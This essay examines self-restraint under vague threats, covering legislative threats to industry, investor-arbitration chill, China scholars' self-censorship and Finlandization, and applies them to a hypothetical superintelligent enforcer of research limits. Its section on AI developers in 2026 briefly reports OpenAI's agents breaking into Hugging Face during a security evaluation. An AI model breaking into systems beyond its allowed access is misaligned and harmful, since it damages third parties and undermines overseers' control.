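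The threat of legislation prompted both the paper and PVC industries to act. But once their promises had averted a law, the authorities supervised them only weakly. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert explain by market incentives. Paper mills want waste paper anyway because it is a cheap raw material, whereas collecting and cleaning old PVC can cost more than making new plastic.

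*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) describes this kind of arrangement as a bargain. A legislator who threatens a law also promises, usually implicitly, to drop it if the industry changes its ways. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and a voluntary programme would cost 30. If the programme cuts the chance of a law from 50 per cent to 10, it saves the industry 40 on average, so it is worth running. Suppose that a few years later the legislature has moved on to other subjects, and abandoning the programme would raise the chance of a law by only 10 percentage points, an average cost of 10. If finishing the programme would cost another 20, the industry has a reason to let it lapse.

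Individual firms may want to leave even sooner. If twenty equal firms share the programme, each pays 1.5 and would lose 5 under the law. A firm therefore gains by dropping out unless its departure raises the chance of a law by more than 30 percentage points. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, notes that business associations can rarely punish members that drop out severely enough, so self-regulation seldom appears without a government behind it.

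A superintelligent enforcer wouldn't lose interest in this way. It could return to a laboratory at any time with almost no effort, so a code of practice written to keep it away would probably last longer than one meant for a parliament. But the laboratories would also have less to bargain with. Börzel points out that the stronger a government is, the more reason firms have to cooperate with it and the less reason it has to cooperate with them. *How Much Statehood Does it Take* (Börzel 2012) concludes that such arrangements need a "medium" shadow. Governments let industries help write the rules in technical fields partly because the industries know more. According to Halfteck, the growing use of legislative threats increases the power of groups, which practically become "islands of self-regulation". An enforcer that didn't need the laboratories' expertise would give them little of that power.

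Firms also restrain themselves where no government can credibly threaten them. Börzel and Risse argue that other pressures can replace the shadow of hierarchy in countries with weak states. Börzel includes among these the risk of anarchy, foreign governments, competition and the expectations of the local community. Multinational companies in such countries have provided HIV/AIDS services, regulated their own suppliers and sometimes pressed for stricter laws. But she still finds a state behind most of these pressures. Villagers who complain about a mine, for instance, have more influence if a foreign government takes up their complaint.

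### Parliaments that legislate with a court in mind

Alec Stone Sweet's *Governing with Judges* (2000) describes how European parliaments rewrite bills that they expect a constitutional court to strike down. In France, opposition members can send a bill to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect, so debate on a controversial bill soon turns to what the Council will accept. In 1982, the Council rejected the Socialist government's plan to nationalise banks and industrial companies, partly because of how it compensated shareholders. The government offered better terms and went ahead. By Friedrich's rule, one reversal of this kind suggests that the Council also influenced many bills it never ruled on.

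A court ruling may not reveal how far a parliament has held back. In the 1970s, West Germany's governing coalition wanted to give workers as much power as shareholders on the supervisory boards of large companies. Constitutional lawyers warned that this might violate the shareholders' property rights. Parliament's 1976 law gave workers half the seats but gave the chairman, whom the shareholders could choose, a casting vote. Employers challenged the law anyway. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1979 without deciding whether fully equal power would also have been allowed, so the restraint gap may have been large or nonexistent. The Free Democrats, the smaller coalition party, disliked full equality for their own reasons, and the constitutional doubts may have given them a convenient argument.

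Constitutional courts publish their reasons, which helps legislators learn where the limits are. A determined majority can sometimes overrule the court. After France's Constitutional Council struck down parts of an immigration law in 1993, parliament amended the constitution. Governments would find it harder to correct a mistake in the night watchman's mandate.

### Governments that fear a claim for compensation

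More than 3,000 treaties allow foreign investors to claim compensation from a government before a private tribunal. The tribunal cannot strike down a law, but a government that loses may owe hundreds of millions of dollars. Critics say this causes "regulatory chill", in which governments delay, weaken or drop legitimate laws on health or the environment for fear of a claim.

The conditions resemble those that produce over-compliance in Calfee and Craswell's model. Tienhaara (2017) explains in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* that the treaties use vague terms such as "fair and equitable treatment", and that one tribunal's decision does not bind the next. Officials therefore cannot easily predict the outcome of a claim, and even a government that wins may have a large legal bill.

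Studies disagree about how much Canadian officials worry about investment arbitration. Côté interviewed federal regulators of health, safety and the environment and found that most knew little about it, although senior officials and agencies that had experienced a dispute knew more. Van Harten and Scott interviewed provincial officials and found that ministries had changed how they made decisions because of the risk of arbitration, with government lawyers playing a key role. Both findings could be right, because an ordinary regulator needn't think about arbitration if a lawyer later removes the risky parts of her proposal. Laboratories under a global enforcer might work the same way, and their researchers could truthfully say they never thought about the enforcer even if a compliance office turned down their projects because of it.

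Explicit threats are easier to study than this routine caution. Indonesia, for example, allowed open-pit mining in protected forests after investors threatened arbitration. But investors who threaten arbitration usually lobby as well and may threaten to leave the country, so it is hard to tell which tactic worked.

In the best-known case, the tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Australia for requiring plain cigarette packaging, and New Zealand delayed its own plain-packaging law until the dispute was over. Tienhaara calls this cross-border chill. The company didn't have to win to benefit, because every year of delay elsewhere let it keep selling branded packets. The WHO FCTC Knowledge Hub on Legal Challenges, which helps governments defend tobacco laws, says the industry has an especially strong incentive to challenge new measures that other countries might copy.

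Defenders of arbitration draw the opposite lesson from the same case. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the Regulatory Chill Argument Failed Yet Again* (2016) calls regulatory chill a myth. The tribunal dismissed the claim because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company only after the dispute arose, and the packaging law stayed in force. Tienhaara replies that a case dismissed on jurisdiction does not show whether the law would have survived. Uruguay defeated a similar claim on its merits, but its government acknowledged that it could not have defended itself without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg, and a country without such a donor might reasonably have given in.

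A better example for the sceptics is the chemical company Dow's claim over Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide. Dow asked for only 2 million Canadian dollars, less than such a case usually costs, and several observers suspected that it wanted to frighten other Canadian governments that were considering bans. Dow and Canada settled, and Tienhaara sees no sign that the case harmed Canadian pesticide regulation.

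In a broader count, Moehlecke (2021) and her co-authors found that between 1987 and 2017, governments abandoned 24 per cent of the regulations that investors disputed in arbitration. That share is high for a system that cannot order a government to repeal anything, but governments still kept about three-quarters of the disputed regulations and may have abandoned some of the others for other reasons. For example, the pipeline company TransCanada claimed 15 billion dollars after President Obama rejected its Keystone XL project. President Trump later let the project proceed, but Tienhaara thinks the claim is unlikely to have influenced him. The published version of the 2021 paper, *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (2023), treats companies' role in international production as a further source of power over governments. The subtitle of an earlier article, *The Chilling Effect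 of International Investment Disputes* (Moehlecke 2019), calls the challenges to state sovereignty "limited".

A superintelligent enforcer could remove one cause of this chill by deciding quickly. New Zealand waited years for the arbitrators to rule, but an enforcer could settle a dispute over one experiment before other laboratories cancelled theirs. It would have to explain its decision, though. If it stopped one virology project without giving reasons, laboratories everywhere might drop similar work, and there would be no later ruling that they could resume it.

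### AI developers in 2026

The companies that might one day build such an enforcer are a current example of self-restraint. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Earlier that month, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to do the same.

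The threat of a federal law explains little of this. About two weeks before the accord, Trump had rejected legal guardrails for AI (Axios, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). A company that restrained itself only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for it, though it might want rules that bound its competitors too, or prefer one national law to many state laws.

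The European Union poses a more credible threat. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which gives them a reason to welcome outside evaluators.

For at least one decision, an incident explains the evidence better than the law does. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Commission's new power began at about the same time, so the dates alone can't show which led to the pause, but the pause affected the kind of system involved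 in the break-in.

Competition has mostly worked against restraint. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei's essay also called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which would reduce that pressure. He may well believe what he wrote, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so the pledge to admit them is weak evidence of conviction. The accord began with an even weaker legal threat behind it than the PVC agreement had. If the recycling cases are a guide, companies will keep the parts that also help them win customers or avoid further incidents, and neglect the rest unless legislation becomes a credible threat.

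### Finding restraint that leaves no record

A bill that a minister decides not to draft leaves no trace in the parliamentary record. Moehlecke's count starts with regulations that investors disputed, so it omits any that governments never proposed. Tienhaara adds that officials are reluctant to admit giving up a good law out of fear, especially if their government is still signing the treaties that caused the fear. Many researchers have therefore relied on individual cases. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill*, complain that anecdotes and case studies dominate the evidence, and set out to test for regulatory chill in environmental regulation around the world.

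Researchers can compensate for the missing record by looking for changes in the threat. New Zealand's case is persuasive because the country waited while the claim against Australia was pending and passed its own law in 2016, after the tribunal dismissed that claim. The PVC agreement is similarly useful because the threat that produced it later faded.

Researchers can also study how decision-makers reasoned at the time. *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (Tobin 2018) examines legislative discussions of cigarette packaging in Australia and Latin America. Such records can show that lawmakers considered arbitration, but a lawmaker who already opposes a health law may cite the risk of a claim because it sounds more respectable than siding with a tobacco company.

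Both methods would work badly under a global enforcer. Its threat would cover every country all the time, so researchers would have no unthreatened country for comparison. They could compare the years before and after it took power, but the arrival of superintelligence would have changed much else in those years. Meeting minutes would also be less reliable, because people who knew the enforcer could read them might leave out their real reasons.

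The enforcer could get better evidence by raising a published limit in one field and leaving it unchanged in a similar one. Suppose laboratories in both fields had stopped at 40 under a limit of 60. If the enforcer raised the limit to 70 in one field and only the laboratories there expanded to 50, the old limit had probably been restraining them, even though they had never come near it.

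## Surveys, interviews and censorship records under vague prohibitions

That test needs a published limit, and people who write about Chinese politics have seldom had one. Soviet authorities published handbooks of forbidden phrases. China's Communist Party mostly left writers and editors to judge how far they could go, according to Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature. In *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay on the website ChinaFile, he compares the Party's power over them to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves, but the people underneath still adjust their behaviour.

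The Party wants people to keep quiet about certain political subjects, whereas a night watchman would have no such aim. The Chinese evidence is therefore a better guide to how people respond to prohibitions with unclear limits than to how a narrow enforcer would behave.

### Stories about where the line is

In 2001, China arrested two visiting sociologists and accused them of spying. Gao Zhan was a legal resident of the United States, and Li Shaomin was an American citizen. When Li asked why he was under arrest, his captors replied, "You yourself know the reason." The charges mentioned "internal" documents, although bookshops sold some of these openly and many other scholars used them without trouble.

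Link thinks such vagueness is deliberate and sees four advantages in it for the authorities. If other scholars had known exactly what Gao had done, most could have carried on with their work, but since they didn't, any of them might be next. A vague charge also makes each person careful about everything. During the campaign against "spiritual pollution" in the 1980s, the authorities punished some people for long hair, and nobody knew what length was allowed. A prisoner who has to guess the charge may confess to something the police did not know about. And if a rule forbids what many people do, officials can use it against anyone they dislike.

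That summer, a young professor cancelled a research trip to China, although she worked on the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She had no idea what might be dangerous. She didn't think it was her subject, but it might have been her friends or her itinerary. She was in the same position as the laboratory that thinks any activity has a small chance of being prohibited, and gives up everything because the penalty is ruinous.

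In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) looked at how people infer limits that the authorities leave unstated. They note that official punishment, prison and violence affect far fewer than 1 per cent of Chinese journalists and lawyers, and ask what keeps the others in line. Part of their answer is "control parables", stories about people who went too far. Suppose an editor loses her job a month after running an article about a mine. Her colleagues may decide that mines are off limits, though her boss may have wanted to get rid of her for years. Such stories are guesswork, and some encourage people to take risks, but they are often the only guidance a journalist has.

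Link has done this kind of guessing himself. In China Books Review (2025), he recalls that after the authorities turned him back at Beijing, he searched his memory for the "error" responsible. He had written about repression and translated dissidents, so there were several possibilities. Liu Binyan, an exiled Chinese journalist, congratulated him on finding out what it felt like to be Chinese.

An enforcer that rarely acted would produce very few of these stories, but everyone would know them. If it halted one virology project in thirty years, virologists would still be discussing the case at the end of that period, and most would have some of the facts wrong. Even if the enforcer explained its decision, it might have to leave out technical details that a terrorist could use, and other laboratories would need those details to tell how their own work differed from the halted project.

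### How many scholars hold back

*Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) reports a 2018 survey emailed to 1,967 social scientists who studied China from outside the mainland, mostly in North America and Europe. Of these, 562 completed it. About 9 per cent of respondents said that in the past ten years the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning. Only 12 believed that China had banned them.

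Far more had changed their behaviour. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) later asked China scholars in Japan many of the same questions.

| | Mostly Western scholars, 2018 | Scholars in Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Detained briefly or physically threatened | 2.5% | 3% |
| Described a project in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
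| Moved a project to something less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Dropped a project | 15.5% | 10.5% |

Reported threats and reported self-restraint differ partly because Greitens and Truex asked about repression in the past ten years but about self-restraint over a whole career. Still, 67 per cent of their respondents thought their work was sensitive, and 68 per cent had never had any direct sign of this from the government, so at least a third of the sample must have thought so without such a sign. They may have been right, since the government often passes its warnings through Chinese colleagues. One respondent wrote that you find out where the border is only when you have crossed it.

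Some of this restraint was a reasonable safety margin. Many scholars said they kept quiet to protect people in China who had talked to them, and a researcher might avoid Xinjiang because her interviewees could go to prison. Describing a project differently on a visit to Beijing may not change the research. The figure for dropped projects comes closest to measuring lost work, though it doesn't show which projects the government would have stopped.

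The figures could be too low, because people don't like to admit to self-censorship. A third of Greitens and Truex's respondents knew somebody else who had dropped a project, about twice as many as admitted doing it themselves, although several may have had the same colleague in mind. The figures could also be too high, because scholars who had been in trouble may have been keener to answer. The lower rates in Japan, where most of the people contacted replied, fit that explanation, but the Japanese sample also included many specialists in literature and philosophy, who had less to fear.

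Ito and colleagues also found signs of control parables. China has detained several scholars from Japanese universities, and about a third of respondents said that these cases had influenced their choice of topic at least somewhat. Among those who supervised graduate students, 43 per cent had told students to consider political sensitivity or to rethink a topic because of it, and even in literature 24 per cent had done so. A student whose supervisor steers her away from a subject never has a project to drop, so her answers to a later survey might show no self-censorship.

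Junior scholars were more cautious in the 2018 survey. About 21 per cent of assistant professors had dropped a project, compared with 14 per cent of full professors. Greitens and Truex suggest that a long ban can free a scholar to criticise the government because she has nothing left to lose, whereas a delayed visa keeps her careful. An enforcer that punished minor breaches with short suspensions might therefore frighten people more than one that used rare, permanent bans.

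Scholars in democracies also react to their own governments. Ito and colleagues cite work by Xie and others (2023) on Chinese American scientists caught up in the rivalry between the United States and China. Many of these scientists avoided federal research funding or considered emigrating, although nobody had forbidden them to apply for grants. They could at least seek other funding or move abroad, but under a global enforcer scientists would have no other country to move to.

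### Asking people who won't say

Ordinary citizens may hide their opinions from pollsters too, so political scientists use list experiments. They show half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half also sees a sensitive one, such as "I have confidence in the central government." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.7, about 70 per cent of people have confidence in the government, though nobody has revealed which statements they agree with. If 90 per cent say they have confidence when asked directly, about 20 per cent are overstating their support.

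Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four online list experiments in China and found that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 percentage points. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* reports that the published version gives 25 points, and also finds that people overstate their trust. Wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents concealed the most. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* finds a bigger gap, with support above 90 per cent in direct questions and between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments. An earlier experiment by Wenfang Tang found no concealment, but some of its statements were easy to check, such as whether a person went to a sports match every week. Interviewers have also seen people count the items on their fingers.

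*In Search of Self-Censorship* finds that in many authoritarian countries, people skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, so the questions may not frighten them much. This is weaker evidence about China, because skipping is more common where nobody competes in elections for the top office. A frightened person may also answer falsely rather than skip a question, since skipping could look suspicious.

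People lose almost nothing by lying to a pollster, so these results are weak evidence of what they would give up in their work. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition* is more relevant. It suggests that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of people from joining protests against the regime. But the government does suppress such protests, so people who stay at home have correctly judged what it will tolerate, and their restraint gap may be zero.

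Some of the concealment may also have little to do with the state. *Reputational Self-Censorship* uses discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, to study people who hide their views for fear of what other citizens will think. This resembles Penney's conformity theory. A list experiment can't separate this motive from fear of the state, because it hides each person's answer from everyone.

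Researchers could try a list experiment with laboratory scientists under a global enforcer, using "I have dropped a project because of the enforcer" as the sensitive statement. It would work only if the scientists believed their answers were secret, and they would have trouble believing that while a superintelligence watched their laboratories.

### What the censors left online

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied the censors instead of the people they censored. In the first half of 2011, their system collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them, then repeatedly checked which had disappeared. The researchers analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts.

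Websites removed about 13 per cent of posts, usually within a day. Criticism of the government made no measurable difference to whether a post was removed. Websites deleted about 80 per cent of posts on topics connected with protests, crowds or people who had organised them before, but only about 10 per cent on subjects such as food prices and the one-child policy. They left up a post that accused a city government of shameless greed and said its officials all had mistresses. Censors deleted another that praised official housing policy and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou.

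Many of these bloggers wrote such things despite vague rules and a harsh government, so those conditions alone are not enough to silence people. But the bloggers had less to lose than Link's young professor. A blogger who crossed the line usually had a post deleted, while she might have lost her freedom or her access to China. In the laboratory example, too, an actor who loses only the blocked project goes much closer to the line than one who also faces a heavy penalty. Bloggers could also learn where the line was from frequent deletions.

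King and colleagues say that their method does not capture self-censorship, since the data exclude posts that people never wrote, and that they did not study arrests or threats. They expect the discussions they couldn't observe to include those that matter most to the government. Their records are therefore compatible with a great deal of fear among journalists and activists, even if many ordinary people complained freely.

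Bloggers would also have found it hard to predict what the censors would remove, even though the censors were fairly consistent, because the decision depended on what other people did. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy it in Zhejiang province. The rumour was not political, but the censors removed it, apparently because crowds were acting on it. A harmless remark could therefore be allowed in the morning and forbidden by evening. An enforcer that judged research by its likely consequences could surprise a laboratory in the same way, for example if another team's discovery made a routine experiment dangerous.

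Researchers disagree about what the censors were trying to suppress. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the theory of King and colleagues with the view that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Evidently, outsiders can study a large body of decisions and still disagree about the rule behind them.

In her book *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, argues that the Chinese government uses fear mainly against prominent people such as journalists and activists. With everyone else, it relies more on making information tiresome to find, for instance by blocking websites, and on burying it under other material. Someone who gives up on a blocked website isn't afraid, and may not know what she has missed. If an enforcer removed instructions for making dangerous viruses, it might similarly put students off neighbouring subjects without frightening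 them.

### Companies that answer for other people

Private companies do much of the deleting. The Chinese government holds websites responsible for what their users post, and can fine them or shut them down. King and colleagues report that a single site may employ up to 1,000 censors.

This gives a company a reason to remove more than the government demands. Suppose the company gains 1 from each post on its website and loses 1,000 from each forbidden post it leaves up. It should then delete any post that has more than a one in a thousand chance of being forbidden. The writer may lose much more than 1, but the company doesn't bear that loss, just as the safety officer in the earlier example doesn't bear the loss from the abandoned research. American copyright law gives websites a similar incentive.

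One of King and colleagues' cases looks like such over-removal. The central government supported Chen Fei, an environmental activist, but a local website in Wenzhou deleted every post in favour of his environmental lottery. King and colleagues think the reason was his record of organising people. But the website's staff may just have been nervous, or a local official may have disliked him. King and colleagues can only sometimes tell from their data who made the decision, so they can't measure how much companies remove on their own initiative.

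Link describes similar caution in firms that wanted to do business in China. An analyst at an international investment firm wrote a report on a state-run oil company, and Chinese officials thought the report was too negative. Two executives took him to Beijing to apologise, and nobody had to forbid him to write another honest report. Gordon Chang, a lawyer who left his practice to write a book predicting China's collapse, expected no major law firm to hire him afterwards and didn't blame them.

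A superintelligent enforcer could do its own monitoring, but companies might still fear losing money if it halted a customer's project. A supplier of synthetic DNA might refuse any order that vaguely resembled a listed virus, and an insurer might refuse to cover the laboratory that placed it. A virologist there would then face a much stricter limit than the enforcer's own, and she might never find out who had set it.

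### Correcting people who are too careful

The Chinese government can benefit when scholars exaggerate the danger, so it has little reason to correct them. But it can be clear when it wants something specific. Link mentions an American who had helped publish *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of internal documents about the 1989 massacre. When he asked why China had refused him a visa, an official replied that the problem was the lack of certain apologies. A narrow enforcer would want only a few specific things, so it could tell a historian of the Tang dynasty that she had nothing to worry about.

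The reassurance might come too late. Link noticed that China scholars who observe a taboo for long enough come to feel that it is natural and that breaking it is bad manners, and he found the same tendency in himself. After a generation of avoiding a subject, virologists might consider it irresponsible or uninteresting, and they would sincerely say in a survey that the enforcer had not influenced their choice.

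People can also learn to live with vague limits, as long as the authority applies them consistently. China Heritage describes how Chinese writers from the late 1970s perfected the "line ball", a table tennis term for a shot that just clips the edge. Many of them still had considerable room to write despite censoring themselves. That room has shrunk under Xi Jinping, and what the writers had learned about the old limits no longer protects them. The night watchman is supposed to keep improving itself, so laboratories that had learned to work with one version would need some assurance that the next would interpret the mandate in the same way.

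## Finland beside the Soviet Union

For more than forty years, the 1948 Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance with the Soviet Union limited what Finland could do. The treaty was mainly about a German attack, but it came to be interpreted more broadly, though its wording stayed the same. By the 1970s, Soviet leaders were citing it in talks about a trade agreement, and Finnish politicians were considering Soviet wishes when they chose ministers. Finland nevertheless remained a parliamentary democracy with a market economy.

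### A treaty about Germany

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, the second time alongside Germany. It lost both wars and a good deal of territory, but it kept its constitution. In February 1948, Stalin proposed a pact against future German aggression and pointed out that Hungary and Romania had already signed one (Stalin, 1948, *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi*). Finnish leaders had expected something like this. According to Mannerheim.fi, a biographical website, President Gustaf Mannerheim had drafted such an agreement in January 1945, though he later opposed the idea.

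The Hungarian pact was a military alliance, and Finland's next president, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, didn't want one. According to a press report from that March, Papers Past's *Soviet-Finnish Treaty*, he and his government instructed their negotiators that Soviet troops should come only if Finland asked for them, and that Finnish troops should fight only on Finnish soil. *Dismantling the Soviet Security System* (Kansikas, 2017) adds that someone on the Finnish side leaked the limits of what Finland could accept. Soviet negotiators then stopped seeking an alliance.

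The treaty required Finland to defend its territory if Germany or a German ally attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. Soviet forces would help if necessary, but only after consultations that both governments had agreed to. Neither country could join an alliance directed against the other, and both promised not to interfere in each other's affairs. The preamble mentioned Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts.

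Finnish voters soon used the freedom this left them. In July 1948, the communist-led alliance fell from 51 seats in parliament to 38, according to Country Studies, a US Library of Congress series. The Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a government without the communists, who stayed out of office until 1966. Soviet leaders did not invoke the treaty.

### The night frost and the note

Soviet leaders were less tolerant in 1958 than they had been ten years earlier. That August, Fagerholm formed a five-party government with 137 of parliament's 200 seats. It included conservatives and again excluded the communists, who had just become the largest parliamentary group. Soviet leaders particularly disliked two of the Social Democratic ministers. They withdrew their ambassador and suspended trade talks, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that a "night frost" had fallen on relations.

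The treaty gave the Soviet Union no say over Finnish cabinets, but Finns brought this one down themselves. It collapsed in December when ministers from the Agrarian League, President Urho Kekkonen's party, resigned. An Agrarian minority government replaced it in January 1959, and relations with the Soviet Union recovered. The Social Democrats, one of the country's largest parties, stayed out of government until 1966. By Friedrich's rule, this one reversal suggests that Soviet wishes also influenced many later cabinets that provoked no crisis.

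On 30 October 1961, the Soviet government invoked the treaty in a note to Finland that described West German militarism as a threat of war and proposed military consultations. The Berlin Wall was less than three months old, and on the same day the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Finnish leaders had tried for years to avoid such consultations, because many Finns saw letting in the Red Army as a first step towards annexation.

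The note also arrived less than three months before a presidential election. Social Democrats, conservatives and several smaller parties had united behind Olavi Honka, a former chancellor of justice, to defeat Kekkonen. Kekkonen dissolved parliament early, apparently to reassure Soviet leaders about the direction of Finnish politics, and then flew to Novosibirsk to see Khrushchev. Honka withdrew on the day the two men met. Khrushchev agreed to postpone the consultations. He left Finland to watch developments in northern Europe and suggest measures if it saw a danger, so official Finnish policy now included some of the work of anticipating Soviet fears.

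In the note, the Soviet government asked for talks about defence, and Finland's opposition gave up its candidate. Historians still disagree about whether the note was mainly a reaction to Germany or an attempt to keep Kekkonen in office, and some suspect that he encouraged it.

### "For Kekkonen"

Kekkonen had already linked his own position to Soviet goodwill. In a 1960 speech to members of parliament, quoted in Singleton's *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'* (1981), he said that "whoever is for Kekkonen is for friendship with the Soviet Union", and that whoever was against him was against that friendship.

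A politician trusted to interpret a powerful neighbour has a reason to exaggerate what it forbids, if doing so holds back his rivals before it holds him back. They can't easily prove him wrong, because the only sure test is to defy the neighbour, and the whole country would suffer any retaliation. Finnish politicians of several parties cultivated their own contacts at the Soviet embassy, partly so they could claim to know what was acceptable. Under such conditions, the restraint gap depends on local politicians' ambitions as well as on fear.

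Kekkonen remained president for almost 26 years. In 1973, parliament extended his term by four years without an election. Supporters argued that only he could reassure Soviet leaders while Finland completed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community. The conservative National Coalition was out of government from 1966 to 1987, although it became the second-largest party in 1979. That year the speaker of parliament, Johannes Virolainen, attributed its exclusion to "general reasons", which Finns took to mean Soviet disapproval. Kekkonen rebuked him for the remark.

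It is hard to tell how much of this Kekkonen made up. Soviet leaders did prefer him, so his warnings were at least partly true. He was also a skilful politician who might have won many of these contests anyway, but Honka's withdrawal and the 1973 extension meant that voters never found out whether he would have.

A global enforcer could face the same problem. A minister who wanted to close a rival's laboratory could claim that the enforcer was about to object to it, and a large company could say the same about a competitor's AI system. The enforcer could publicly correct them. Soviet leaders, however, had little reason to correct Kekkonen, just as the Chinese authorities had little reason to correct nervous scholars.

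### What Finns gave up and what they kept

Most of the restraint had little to do with a German attack.

| What Finns held back | What the treaty said about it |
|---|---|
| Joining NATO | Ruled out alliances directed against the Soviet Union |
| Free trade with the EEC, for about a year | Nothing specific, though the Soviet leader cited the treaty |
| Coalitions that Soviet leaders disliked | Nothing, and both sides promised not to interfere |
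| Anti-Soviet books and films | Nothing |
| Asylum for Soviet defectors | Nothing |
| Public criticism of Soviet policy | Nothing beyond a general promise of friendship |

Between 1944 and 1946, Soviet officials on the commission that oversaw the armistice demanded that Finnish public libraries remove more than 1,700 books. Finns went on restricting such material themselves after the commission left in 1947. The film board banned *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* (1970), a Finnish director's adaptation of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel about a Soviet labour camp. In 1974, Solzhenitsyn's usual Finnish publisher declined *The Gulag Archipelago*, and the first volume in Finnish came out in Sweden. Finnish border guards usually returned Soviet citizens who fled across the border, so many refugees tried to cross Finland to Sweden without being caught.

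Finland nevertheless kept competitive elections, independent courts, private companies and its own army. It also traded increasingly with the West. It became an associate of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) in 1961, after promising to give Soviet goods the same tariff cuts as EFTA goods.

The EEC agreement took longer. When Kekkonen visited Moscow in August 1972, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked him to postpone signing it. According to Kansikas, Brezhnev cited the 1948 treaty and asked whether "certain forces in Finland" might use the EEC agreement to revise that treaty. Finland waited, made a separate agreement with the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, and signed with the EEC in 1973. Soviet pressure delayed the EEC agreement, so a list of what Finland eventually signed understates how much that pressure restrained Finnish policy.

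The treaty's reach grew because parts of it were loosely worded. Korhonen (1973), in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, written while he was a senior official in Finland's foreign ministry, notes that the two military articles were precise, while those on friendship and cooperation were loose. Hardly anyone paid attention to the loose articles in 1948, but they became the more important part in practice as the danger of a German attack faded. Korhonen welcomed this as healthy flexibility. But a promise of friendship has no obvious limit, and it could apply to a newspaper editorial as easily as to a trade agreement. If invasions became rare under the night watchman, most disputes would likewise be about its vaguer duties, such as preventing extortion.

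Korhonen also thought that neither side should have to demand that the other fulfil the treaty, because a demand would amount to an accusation. This gave Finland a reason to act before the Soviet Union asked.

### Whether restraint bought independence

"Finlandization" became a common term for this kind of restraint, though the people who popularized it were mostly worried about West Germany. Singleton traces one of its first academic uses to Richard Löwenthal, a professor in West Berlin, in 1962. The conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss and others later used it to attack Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of better relations with the East, arguing that it would lead West Germany to defer to the Soviet Union as Finland did. Many Finns resented the comparison.

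Critics disagreed about how far the deference went. One definition that Singleton quotes limits it to foreign policy and leaves a Finlandized country with almost complete authority at home. The same author wrote of subservience in the theatre and literature, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. The Norwegian writer Nils Ørvik portrayed Kekkonen as the Kremlin's errand boy.

Singleton defends the Finnish policy as a choice to give way on inessential matters to protect the essential ones. Paasikivi had favoured this approach since tsarist times, when Finland was part of the Russian Empire. In Singleton's view, Paasikivi's realism eventually preserved Finland's independence and way of life.

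That argument gives restraint too much credit. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Finland and the three Baltic states. The Baltic states agreed and lost their independence within a year, whereas Finland refused, fought and survived. In 1948, according to Country Studies, Paasikivi showed Soviet leaders that they would have to use force to get everything they wanted, which they were reluctant to do. Restraint probably helped by giving them less reason to fight another war, but Finland's army had already shown them how hard such a war would be.

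Korhonen's favourable account is less persuasive. He wrote that outsiders' fears for Finland's independence had proved groundless, and called some interpretations of the treaty heard in Finland "products of political immaturity". He may have believed this, but a Finnish diplomat could hardly have published the opposite in 1973.

The Danish political scientist Hans Mouritzen tried to turn the insult "Finlandization" into a theory in his book *Finlandization* (1988). *Hans Mouritzen* (Underdal 1991), a review of the book, explains its central idea, "adaptive acquiescence", in which a government accepts that it will give up more than it gains in dealing with a stronger power in order to preserve what it values most, such as its autonomy, identity and territory. Mouritzen expected the government's concessions to change with international tension and with the balance between the stronger power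 and its main rival. He tested seven hypotheses, mostly on Denmark and Sweden before and during the Second World War, and the evidence supported some and contradicted others.

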